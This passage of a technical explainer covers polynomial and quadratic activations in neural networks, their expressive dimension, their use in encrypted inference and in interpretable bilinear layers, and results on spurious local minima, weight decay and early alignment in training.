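dm/dt = 2m (s − m).

This is the logistic equation that a mode follows in a two-layer linear network, so learning has the same plateau and quick rise. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that networks with random starting weights learn the target's directions one after another, in order of strength, even when the number of directions grows with the number of inputs.

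The matrix W W^T has no negative eigenvalues, a restriction that linear networks do not have. With only positive outgoing weights, a quadratic network therefore cannot learn the product x_1 x_2. Under this loss, its best approximation is (x_1 + x_2)²/4 minus its average, which matches the eigenvalue 1/2 but not −1/2. Trainable outgoing weights, or a fixed mixture of positive and negative ones, remove the restriction.

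Replacing W by W O, where O is a rotation matrix, rotates the hidden layer but leaves W W^T and the network's output unchanged. The weights of a single hidden unit are therefore an arbitrary mixture of the directions the network has learned, so Ben Arous and colleagues measure learning by how much of each target direction lies in the span of all the units' weight vectors. In a ReLU network, by contrast, rotating the hidden layer generally changes the function the network computes.

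The matrix form also allows training without gradient descent. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes a method that starts with no hidden units and adds one at a time. The gradient of the loss with respect to M is a matrix, and the unit that reduces the loss fastest has its weight vector along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, so each step is a standard eigenvalue problem. In the paper's experiments, the method was competitive with the best methods of the time for networks with one hidden layer.

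No such guarantee exists for ReLU or sigmoid units (the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1). Livni and colleagues show, under an assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU or sigmoid networks once the number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs, unless the weights are tightly bounded. Polynomial networks of any fixed depth, however, can be learned in polynomial time by treating each product of inputs as a separate input and fitting a linear model. They also become hard to learn when depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

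### Even functions

Squaring removes the sign of w·x, so a quadratic network without biases computes an even function, meaning that f(−x) = f(x). It therefore cannot represent a function as simple as f(x) = x_1. If pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, it cannot distinguish a photograph from its negative. Adding more layers does not help, because the first layer discards the sign.

Biases solve this problem, since

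(w·x + b)² = (w·x)² + 2b (w·x) + b²

contains a linear term and a constant. For example, ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/4 equals x. The matrix form survives if the input gets one extra coordinate that always equals 1, which turns M into a slightly larger matrix whose last row and column hold the linear terms and the constant.

### A fixed number of coefficients

For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784, so the symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 = 307,720 free entries. Once a one-output network has 784 squaring units, adding more does not let it compute any new functions, whereas adding ReLU units always does. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, note that polynomials are the only activations for which the functions a network can compute all lie in a finite-dimensional space. This is closely related to the theorem that one-hidden-layer networks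 with polynomial activations are not universal approximators.

The maximum degree doubles with each additional squaring layer. With 784 inputs, three hidden layers of squaring units compute a polynomial of degree 8, which has about 3.7 × 10^18 coefficients, far more than any network has weights. In deep polynomial networks, the number and arrangement of the weights therefore matter much more than the limit on the degree.

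Because the degree doubles with every layer, squaring networks can also approximate other functions efficiently. Livni and colleagues proved that a squaring network can approximate a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and bounded weights to within ε, with a depth that grows only as log log(1/ε). They also proved that squaring networks of moderate size can compute any function of binary inputs that a program can compute quickly, if the depth can grow with the program's running time.

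### Counting what a network can express

Kileel and colleagues measure expressive power by the dimension of the set of functions an architecture can compute, meaning the number of independent ways the function can change as the weights vary. Each hidden unit has one redundant weight, because scaling its outgoing weights can cancel a scaling of its incoming weights. The dimension is therefore at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, and it also cannot exceed the number of coefficients in the output polynomials.

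The dimension can be lower than this count. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has 8 weights and 2 redundancies, which leaves 6. A quadratic polynomial in three variables without lower-order terms also has 6 coefficients, but squaring units reach only 5 dimensions. This is because M is a 3-by-3 matrix of rank at most 2, so its determinant must be zero, which removes one degree of freedom. If the units cube their inputs instead, the dimension is 6.

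Multiple outputs create similar constraints. In a network with two inputs, two squaring units and three outputs, each output is a linear combination of the same two squares, so the three output polynomials are always linearly dependent. The set of functions the network can compute therefore has dimension 8, although the outputs have 9 coefficients in total.

Polynomial activations can increase the dimension of the set of functions a network can compute. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and 10 outputs has 300 weights. If it is linear, it can compute any 10-by-10 matrix and nothing else, so the dimension is 100. With squaring units, the dimension is 280. This follows from a theorem in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), which proves that a network whose layers all have the same width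 reaches the maximum possible dimension for every power from 2 upwards.

For layers of different widths, Kileel and colleagues conjectured that a high enough power always achieves the maximum, and Finkel and colleagues proved it for networks in which every layer before the output has at least two units. Their bound on this power grows with the square of the width. If the widest hidden layer has 10 units, any power above 2,053 is enough. Usevich and colleagues then reduced the requirement to twice the layer's width minus one, or 19 for a layer of 10 units. In *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, Massarenti and Mella (2025) proved the result again by a geometric argument. They also showed that if the network has at least two outputs, its function almost always determines its weights, apart from the order and scale of the hidden units.

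The last two results never apply to squaring networks, because even a layer with two units needs a power of at least 3, and the theorem does not cover layers with one unit. Researchers who use squaring have to examine each architecture separately unless all its layers are equally wide.

In 2019, Kileel and colleagues computed the narrowest networks for which the set of possible output polynomials has full dimension, and found that the layers always widened and then narrowed. The team conjectured that this holds in general. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (Dao and Rodriguez, 2026) disproved the conjecture with a squaring network whose layers, from input to output, have 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 and 1 units. Its output is a polynomial of degree 64 in two variables, with 65 coefficients, and the set of polynomials it can produce has the full dimension of 65.

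Removing a single unit from any hidden layer brings the network's dimension below 65. For example, if the narrow layer in the middle has three units instead of four, the dimension drops to 39. The three units compute polynomials of degree 8 with 9 coefficients each, or 27 coefficients. The remaining layers compute a polynomial of degree 4 in three quantities, which has 15 coefficients, and 3 rescalings are redundant, so the dimension is 27 + 15 − 3 = 39. Dao and Rodriguez also proved that the conjecture does hold for networks with up to three weight matrices.

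### Replacing ReLU in a working classifier

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on a client's data without reading it. The common schemes support only addition and multiplication, so they can run a polynomial network directly but cannot directly compute ReLU, max(0, z). Other cryptographic protocols can evaluate ReLU, but they use a lot of resources. One such protocol needs 17.5 kilobytes of data per ReLU, which adds up to hundreds of gigabytes for one image in a large classifier, according to *Sisyphus* (Garimella, Jha and Reagen, 2021). The paper cites earlier work in which replacing every ReLU with z² made the online part of the computation up to 2,843 times faster.

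The savings are useful only if the classifier still works. Garimella and colleagues tried to replace every ReLU with a polynomial in eight types of network, from small ones for handwritten digits to 32-layer image classifiers. The image datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of small photographs, and the harder TinyImageNet.

The simplest replacement was z/2, the straight line obtained from a Taylor expansion of ReLU around zero, which makes the network linear. The accuracy of a two-layer network for handwritten digits dropped from 98.0 to 86.3 per cent, and most of the deeper networks did little better than guessing. These networks kept the weights they had learned with ReLU, so these results don't measure how well a linear network could do if trained for the task.

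The other methods used true polynomials:

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | ReLU | Fitted polynomial | Squaring, trained by imitation | The same with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.5% | 1.3% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| VGG11 | 90.5% | 8.5% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.8% | 13.3% | training diverged | 82.3% |
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 13.6% | training diverged | 83.6% |
| ResNet32 | 91.7% | 90.5% | training diverged | 56.9% |
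| MobileNetV1 | 91.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 48.0% |

Garimella and colleagues replaced each ReLU in a trained network with a polynomial of degree 2 to 9, fitted to approximate the ReLU over some interval. They searched for the best degree and interval for each network but did not retrain the weights. Random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and some results are lower because outputs that overflowed the number format counted as errors.

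The imitation method trains a squaring network to reproduce the hidden values of a trained ReLU network, one layer at a time, and then finishes with ordinary training. This worked for networks of up to 11 layers. The results in the last column also use a normalisation step that rescales each unit's input to a fixed range before squaring it.

Garimella and colleagues attribute the failures to "escaping activations". ReLU never increases a number's magnitude, but a polynomial of degree two or more does when the input is large enough. Squaring 1.5 eight times in a row gives about 10^45, which is more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold, while doing the same to 0.9 gives about 2 × 10^−12. In a real network, the weights between layers can counteract this growth, but small errors early in the network also compound.

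Normalisation stopped the growth during training. At test time, the network used stored averages of the minimum and maximum instead of the true values for each input, and activations started to grow again. When the researchers computed the true minimum and maximum, the activations stayed close to those of the ReLU network, but this brought back the maximum operation they had set out to remove.

ResNet32 does not fit this pattern. With fitted polynomials, it lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on TinyImageNet. It was the deepest network in the table with a standard layer count, so depth alone does not make the replacement fail.

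### Keeping the inputs in range

A low-degree polynomial can resemble ReLU only over a limited interval. Between −1 and 1, the best quadratic approximation is

z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16,

which is never off by more than 1/16. At z = −10, it gives about 45, whereas ReLU gives 0. Inputs that would switch a ReLU unit off completely can therefore produce the largest outputs in the layer. Widening the interval increases the error in proportion, because ReLU has the same shape at every scale. Between −7 and 7, the best quadratic is off by up to 7/16, or about 0.44. *PRISM* (2025), a system for encrypted inference, gives a maximum error of 0.33 for a polynomial of degree 4 on the same interval. It uses an approximation of softplus instead, a smooth function that resembles ReLU without the kink.

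In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023) added a penalty during training whenever the input to an activation function left a small interval, so that the network learned weights that kept these inputs in range. With this penalty, they trained polynomial versions of ResNet-110, and of a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights on the large ImageNet dataset. The accuracy came close to that of the ReLU versions, though they acknowledge that a gap remains. Encrypted inference on large models was 3 to 110 times faster than with earlier systems.

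More recent systems make other compromises. *Pacifo* (2026) uses a quadratic approximation on the interval from −1 to 1, runs most of the ReLUs unencrypted on the client's own machine, and trains the modified network to imitate the original one. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) learns the polynomial's coefficients together with the weights, and chooses its degree by weighing accuracy against the computation needed under encryption. The selected polynomials have degrees 2 to 4. With them, ResNet-18 reaches 85.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 57.5 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reaches 94.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.

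These accuracies need two qualifications. Elkhatib and colleagues clip each input to a learned range before applying the polynomial, and clipping requires a comparison, so the complete activation function is not a polynomial. The vision transformer also runs only its final classification step on encrypted data. Among the earlier methods Elkhatib and colleagues review, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.7 per cent, from AutoFHE, which also chooses its polynomials automatically.

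Polynomial activations can thus perform nearly as well as ReLU in deep classifiers if something keeps their inputs in the interval where the two functions agree. Because such networks approximate ReLU networks, their success is weak evidence for theories about pure squaring networks, which have no such restriction on their inputs.

### Bilinear layers

In language models, polynomial layers can work without imitating ReLU. Many current models use gated linear units, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through an activation function φ:

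(w·x) φ(v·x).

Removing φ gives a bilinear layer, whose units compute (w·x)(v·x). The identity for exclusive or turns each of them into two squaring units:

(w·x)(v·x) = (((w + v)·x)² − ((w − v)·x)²) / 4.

Every output of a bilinear layer has the form x^T Q x, where Q is a symmetric matrix computable from the weights. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make such layers easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presented a first method for doing so. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it on image and language models.

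The method starts from an output direction that has a known meaning, such as the score for the digit 5. The matrix Q for this direction is a weighted sum of the matrices w v^T of all the hidden units, made symmetric by averaging it with its transpose. Nothing is lost in this step because x^T A x is zero for every antisymmetric matrix A. The eigenvectors of Q then give

output = λ_1 (v_1·x)² + λ_2 (v_2·x)² + ...

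Each term depends on one input pattern v_i, and the terms do not interact, so a researcher can inspect the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and ignore the rest. An ordinary ReLU layer has no comparable decomposition, because each unit's contribution depends on whether its input is above or below zero, which has to be checked on data.

### What the weights showed

In a network trained on handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1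 means the same direction).

The eigenvectors also revealed signs of overfitting in networks trained without regularisation, where they put weight on pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used such patterns to design faint masks that make it misclassify digits.

They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. A network must label an image "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. They trained a bilinear network on this task and found a single large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes the required similarity. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared similarity responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The network also needed biases to learn the threshold between the two labels. The method does not work on the conventional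 network from the original challenge, which other researchers had decoded using the training data.

For their language experiments, Pearce and colleagues studied a small transformer with 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They found meaningful directions using sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. One output feature activates after words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. In its matrix Q, features for negation and negative sentiment interact strongly, but either alone has almost no effect. The layer in effect multiplies the two, so that "not" followed by a negative expectation becomes a positive one.

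The eigenvalues fit this reading, since a pure product has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, and this feature has two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment input feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution dominates. Together, the two eigenvectors predict the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active.

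Pearce and colleagues say they hand-picked this example. Across three language models, a single eigenvector predicted the strength of an active feature with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. The results depend heavily on how long the sparse autoencoder trains. In one comparison, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. In a deep model, the method therefore gets the interactions from the weights but still needs data to find the features that interact. It also covers one layer at a time and does not include attention.

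### What bilinear layers cost

Removing φ makes the model slightly worse for the same amount of training data. Pearce and colleagues compared three small transformers that differed only in these layers. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReLU gates and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a smooth gate that many leading open models use. SwiGLU needed 6 per cent fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. For the same training time, the three losses were practically identical (1.337, 1.337 and 1.336), because bilinear layers need less computation. A 2020 study of larger models by Noam Shazeer found bilinear layers better than ordinary ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

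These models did not have escaping activations, probably because transformers of this type divide the input of every layer by its own size. The same kind of exact normalisation kept activations in range in the *Sisyphus* experiments, and an ordinary language model can use it because it does not compute on encrypted data. The division also means that the model as a whole is not a polynomial, although each bilinear layer is quadratic in its rescaled input.

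An existing model can also be converted through further training. SwiGLU's activation is z times a sigmoid of βz, which becomes z/2 when β is zero. Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, over 120 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued training for another 280 million. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the sigmoid, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

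## Can training get stuck in a bad local minimum?

Linear networks trained on squared error have no bad local minima, but ReLU networks have them for almost every dataset. A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. It is global if no other point has a lower loss, and bad, or spurious, otherwise. A spurious minimum is harder to escape than a saddle point, where some small change to the weights still lowers the loss. Whether a ReLU network ends up in a spurious minimum depends on its starting weights, its width and the number of training examples.

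### Why linear networks have none

Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that under squared error, every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is global. They conjectured the same for deeper networks, and Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017) weakened those conditions in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, removed them and allowed any convex, differentiable loss, but required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output.

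Their proof is short. With two weight matrices, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W_2 W_1. For squared error, G is −E in the gradient flow equations above. The loss is convex in the product, so if G is zero, the product is the best possible matrix. At a local minimum the gradients of both layers vanish:

W_2^T G = 0 and G W_1^T = 0.

Suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. If W_1 sends no input direction to zero, the second equation gives G = 0. Otherwise, some nonzero vector u in the hidden layer is orthogonal to every output of W_1, so u^T W_1 = 0. Adding a small multiple of w u^T to W_2, for any vector w, then changes neither the product nor the loss. The new point is close to the old one and has the same loss, so it is also a local minimum and its gradients also vanish. Comparing the first equation at the two points gives u w^T G = 0, so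 w^T G = 0. Since w was arbitrary, G = 0. Deeper networks need the same step once for each remaining layer.

A linear network can have a bad local minimum if the loss is not differentiable. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, y_1 and y_2, and let the loss be |y_1| + max(0, 1 − y_2) at x = 1. If the incoming weight is 0 and the outgoing weights are 1 and 0, both outputs are 0 and the loss is 1. Changing the incoming weight slightly to w and the outgoing weights slightly to a and b gives a loss of 1 + a|w| − bw, which is at least 1 as long as |b| < a. This point is therefore a local minimum, but outputs of 0 and 1 would give a loss of 0.

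### Flat saddles and weight decay

The theorem does not rule out saddle points, and with more than one hidden layer some of them are very flat. In the two-weight network, the loss near zero is about 1/2 − w_1 w_2, which curves downwards along the line w_1 = w_2. With three weights it is about 1/2 − w_1 w_2 w_3, which has no curvature at zero in any direction. Moving every weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001 with two weights and by 0.000001 with three.

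Kawaguchi proved that with one hidden layer, the loss curves downwards in some direction at every saddle, but deeper networks always have some saddles without such a direction. The standard guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddles rely on this downward curvature.

Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, can turn the flat saddle at zero into a local minimum where training can get stuck. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, studied linear networks with one output, any depth and noise in the hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the all-zero point is a saddle if the input-output correlation is strong enough to outweigh the penalty, and the global minimum otherwise. With two or more hidden layers, it is a local minimum for every dataset and every positive penalty, even when a much better solution exists.

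In the three-weight network, give all weights the same value w and set the penalty strength to 0.1. The squared error plus the penalty is

(w³ − 1)² + 0.3 w².

The penalized loss is 1 at w = 0, rises to 1.001 at w = 0.1, then falls to 0.29 at w = 0.96. If the three weights start equal and below 0.1, gradient descent shrinks them to zero and the network learns nothing. This happens because, near zero, the penalty grows with the square of w, while the gain from fitting the data grows only with the cube. In the two-weight network both grow with the square, so a small enough penalty does not create a local minimum at zero.

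The same comparison of powers applies to ReLU networks without biases, because their output also grows at most in proportion to the product of the layers' weights. Ziyin and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units from a standard initialisation. When the correlation between input and output was weak, both got stuck at the zero solution, while linear regression still learned something. Strong enough weight decay also reduced an 18-layer image classifier to the level of a trivial model.

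### Quadratic networks need enough units

A quadratic network with one hidden layer and one output computes x^T M x, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in M. But the network needs enough hidden units to represent the M that best fits the data, so the theorems that rule out bad local minima require a minimum width. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) and *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) prove such theorems for networks that train only the incoming weights. In the table, d is the number of inputs, k the number of hidden units and n the number of training examples.

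| Result | Outgoing weights | Loss | Width needed | Example: d = 784, n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | at least d positive and d negative | squared error | k ≥ 2d | 1,568 units |
| Du and Lee | all equal to 1 | any smooth convex loss, plus weight decay | k ≥ d | 784 units |
| Du and Lee | all equal to 1 | the same, plus a tiny random penalty | k(k + 1)/2 > n | 346 units |

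Under each condition, for any data, every local minimum is global and the loss curves downwards in at least one direction at every saddle. Gradient descent from random starting weights therefore finds a global minimum.

The proof for k ≥ d, where there are at least as many units as inputs, is much like the linear one. Let M = W W^T, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. At a local minimum, G W = 0. If the columns of W span all d directions, G is zero and M is optimal. If they do not, then because k ≥ d, there is a vector u of length 1 with W u = 0. Adding ε v u^T to W, for any vector v, changes M by ε² v v^T. For small ε this cannot lower the loss at a local minimum, so v^T G v is never negative. Together with G W = 0, this is the condition for M to minimize the loss among symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues.

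That best matrix can still fit badly. If the outgoing weights are all 1, for instance, the network cannot represent the product x_1 x_2. To represent every symmetric matrix, a network needs d positive and d negative outgoing weights, which is why Soltanolkotabi and colleagues require twice the width. They also proved that for almost all inputs, such a network fits arbitrary labels perfectly if n is at least d and at most a fixed fraction of d².

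### ReLU networks have bad minima for almost any data

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that the linear result can fail when the activation function has a kink. Their theorem covers networks with biases, one hidden layer of at least two units and one output, trained with squared error. The activation function must multiply positive inputs by a slope greater than zero, and negative inputs by a different slope that is zero or greater. If the data points are distinct and no linear model with a constant term fits them perfectly, the network has infinitely many spurious local minima, all with the same loss as the best linear model.

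Three points are enough to see how the construction works: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best straight line is the constant 2/3, which misses the targets by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Half the sum of the squared errors, the loss that Yun and colleagues use, is then 1/3. Consider a ReLU network with two hidden units,

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1 x + b_1) + a_2 max(0, w_2 x + b_2) + c,

and set w_1 = w_2 = 0, b_1 = 5/3, b_2 = 1, a_1 = 1, a_2 = 0 and c = −1. The output is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3 everywhere. Both units have a positive input at all three points, and this stays true after any small change to the weights. Near this setting, the network therefore computes a straight line through the three points, and no straight line has a loss below 1/3.

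Two ReLU units can nevertheless fit the data exactly, since max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. To reach that fit, at least one unit has to switch off at some data point, which takes a large change in the parameters. For example, if only w_1 changes, it has to move from 0 to above 5/3 or below −5/3 before the first unit switches off anywhere. There are infinitely many of these bad local minima, because multiplying b_1 by any positive number and dividing a_1 by it gives another one.

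The linear network's guarantee can fail even when the activation function is nearly linear. Suppose h multiplies positive inputs by 1.001 and leaves negative inputs unchanged. The construction still gives a local minimum with a loss of 1/3, though the network can reach zero loss. It can do so because h(x) + h(−x) = 0.001|x|, which outgoing weights of 1,000 turn into |x|.

For general data, Yun and colleagues have to show that a better solution than the linear fit exists. They sort the examples by the linear model's prediction and split them at a threshold. Two units with input weights pointing in opposite directions then slightly raise the predictions on one side and lower them on the other. This reduces the loss if the errors on each side do not already cancel. Datasets where the errors cancel at every split need a separate argument.

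Networks with smooth activations can have bad local minima too, though Yun and colleagues show this with one dataset rather than a general theorem. The dataset has three points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), with targets 0, 0 and 1. A network with two hidden units can fit it perfectly with sigmoid, tanh or squaring units, among others, but also has a local minimum with a loss of 1/3. This does not contradict the theorems on quadratic networks, because a bias acts as a third input, and two hidden units are then too few for any guarantee that depends on the number of inputs.

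Spurious local minima can exist even with unlimited, well-behaved data. Yun and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Safran and Shamir, who studied ReLU networks learning to imitate a target network of the same size, with perpendicular weight vectors and normally distributed inputs. A perfect solution existed because the two networks were the same size, and the loss was averaged over all possible inputs. Using experiments and computer-assisted checks, Safran and Shamir found spurious local minima for networks with six or more hidden units.

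### The attempt to extend the linear theorem

Kawaguchi also derived a version of the linear theorem for ReLU networks, but under an unrealistic assumption. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input number through one unit in each layer to the output. Each path contributes that number times the weights along the path if all its units are active, and nothing otherwise. Kawaguchi assumes that each path is active at random, with the same probability for every path and independently of the inputs and weights. Averaged over this randomness, the network's output is a fixed multiple of the output of the linear network with the same weights, so the linear theorem applies.

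Assuming that units are active at random, independently of the input, removes the network's nonlinearity from the averaged loss, because that nonlinearity comes entirely from how the input determines which units are active. For example, the network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) outputs |x| because its first unit is active exactly when x is positive and its second exactly when x is negative. If each unit were instead active at random half of the time, the average output would be x/2 − x/2 = 0.

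Kawaguchi took the assumption from earlier work by Choromanska and others, kept only two of that work's seven assumptions, in weaker form, and acknowledged that a gap remained between theory and practice. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), an overview of the field, calls this kind of assumption, which removes the ReLUs, "somewhat unrealistic". Yun and colleagues proved that without it, Kawaguchi's conclusion is false for networks with one hidden layer on almost any data.

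### Does width help?

Bad minima do little harm if training never reaches them, and wide networks often avoid them. In one experiment, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained networks with smooth softplus units on 100 examples with 10 inputs each, running gradient descent 100 times for each width. With 13 or more hidden units, and so more weights than examples, every run ended at a global minimum.

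Part of the explanation is a 2018 result by Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, which Yun and colleagues also discuss. If a network with one hidden layer has at least as many units as training examples, its loss has no spurious valleys, meaning that from any point a path leads to the lowest loss without going uphill. Each unit's outputs on the n examples form a vector of n numbers. If these vectors span every direction the units could reach, the outgoing weights can move in a straight line to their best values, and a convex loss never rises on the way. If they do not, one unit's vector is a combination of the others. The other units' outgoing weights can then be adjusted to replace its contribution while its own go to zero, which leaves the loss unchanged. Its incoming weights can then change without affecting the loss until its vector adds a new direction.

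For squaring units without biases, these vectors span at most d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, the number of free entries in M, so d(d + 1)/2 units are enough regardless of the number of examples. The theorems for fixed outgoing weights require far fewer units, but this argument also covers networks that train those weights.

Yun and colleagues' local minima exist at every width, and the two results are compatible because those minima are flat. From each one, there is a path along which the loss stays constant at first and eventually decreases. Gradient descent does not follow this path because the gradient is zero along its flat part.

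Chizat and Bach (2018) and Wojtowytsch (2020) showed that gradient flow finds a global minimum in infinitely wide networks if the starting weights of the hidden units point in every direction and either the activation function is smooth or the dataset is infinite. As long as the units cover every direction, some unit can always grow and reduce the loss. Large starting weights also lead to a global minimum in wide networks, but through lazy training.

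### Early alignment

Neither guarantee for infinite width covers a ReLU network trained on a finite dataset, and such networks can converge to a poor fit. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for a dataset like the three points above, but with the outer points slightly closer to the middle and the middle target slightly above zero, such as (−0.95, 1), (0, 0.05) and (0.95, 1). If the starting weights are small enough, and each unit's outgoing weight is at least as large as the length of its incoming weights, a ReLU network of any width converges to the best straight line on these points. That line is the constant 0.68, with a loss of 0.30, although two units can fit the data exactly.

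Training can get stuck because of how the units align while the weights are still tiny. The network's output is then close to zero, so the error at each point is roughly the target. If a unit has incoming weight w, bias b and a positive outgoing weight, gradient flow pulls (w, b) in the direction of the sum of y·(x, 1) over the data points (x, y) where the unit is active. The direction of (w, b) changes much faster than its length grows, so the units settle into a few directions before any of them has a noticeable effect on the output. Boursier and Flammarion call this the early alignment phase, which Maennel and others first described.

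A unit that is active only at the right-hand point is pulled towards (0.95, 1). A unit with those weights is inactive only below x = −1.05, so as the unit turns, it becomes active at the middle point and then at the left-hand one. The pulls from the two outer points then cancel in the first coordinate, and the unit turns towards (0, 1). Units that start out active on the left do the same in mirror image. All the units with positive outgoing weights therefore end up pointing in nearly the same direction and grow together like a single unit that is linear on the data.

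To improve on the best line, the network would need to raise its output at the outer points and lower it in the middle. A unit with a negative outgoing weight cannot help, because ReLU is convex. The unit's output in the middle is never more than the average of its outputs at the two outer points, so subtracting it does at least as much harm at the outer points as good in the middle. A unit with a positive outgoing weight that switches off between the points would help, but the units that had such directions have all turned away from them. Units that were inactive at every point never move. In a simulation on similar data, the network was still at the straight line after two million steps.

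The end point of training can be either a local minimum or a saddle. If every unit's outgoing weight starts out larger than the length of its incoming weight vector, the end point is a local minimum. If the two start out exactly equal, some units may shrink to zero, in which case the end point is a saddle.

The failure also depends on the starting weights and the activation function. If the outgoing weights start out smaller than the incoming ones, some of them change sign during alignment, the units still cover every direction, and training on this dataset reaches the global minimum. Wide leaky ReLU networks also reach it, because units that ReLU would have switched off permanently keep moving. Boursier and Flammarion expect failures in both cases on more complicated data, and they observed one experimentally with unbalanced starting weights. Their theorem concerns regression, and they leave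 open whether classification can fail in the same way.

### When stopping short helps

Failing to reach the global minimum of the training loss can improve predictions on new data. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies targets that are a linear function of d inputs plus random noise. A wide ReLU network could fit the noise exactly, but the paper proves that when the starting weights are small and the number of examples n exceeds roughly d³ log d, a network of any width converges to a nearly linear function. This function is the sum of two ReLU pieces, each the least-squares fit to about half of the data. Its expected error above the noise level shrinks in proportion to d/n, whereas a network that fits the noise typically keeps some excess error however large n is.

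More data has this effect because it simplifies the alignment phase. With few examples, the pull on a unit depends on exactly which points it is active on, and units can settle in very many directions. With many examples, the pull approaches its average over all possible data. Under that average, units in this problem settle in only two directions, one for units with positive outgoing weights and the opposite one for the rest.

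The proof needs special assumptions, including one that keeps inputs away from the boundary where the true linear function is zero. Boursier and Flammarion therefore ran experiments without these assumptions, on networks with 10,000 hidden units and five-dimensional, normally distributed inputs. Up to about 3,000 examples, the trained network fitted the training data perfectly but had a much larger test loss than least squares. Beyond that, it stopped fitting the noise, and its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of units pointing in a direction clearly different from the least-squares solution (a cosine similarity below 0.9 in absolute value) fell from 69 per cent with 500 examples to 9 per cent with 5,000. The remaining 9 per cent slightly lowered the training loss and had little effect on the test loss.

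A linear network would have reached the same solution without any bad minimum, because the least-squares fit is its global minimum. The benefit therefore depends on the target being linear. On the three points, where the target is not linear, the same mechanism gives the network a poor fit. Boursier and Flammarion report similar results in experiments with a more complex target, with a smooth activation function (GELU) and with the Adam optimiser, but without a matching theorem.

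Researchers have found that transformers and image-generating diffusion models no longer fit their training data perfectly when the dataset is large enough. Early alignment is one possible cause. For data with a single input variable, Qiao and others proposed in 2024 that solutions that fit the noise are unstable at ordinary step sizes. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, the network failed to fit the noise even with very small steps, so instability cannot be the whole explanation there. The two researchers say it is unclear which mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, is at work in the larger models.

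## Which solution does training choose when many fit the data?

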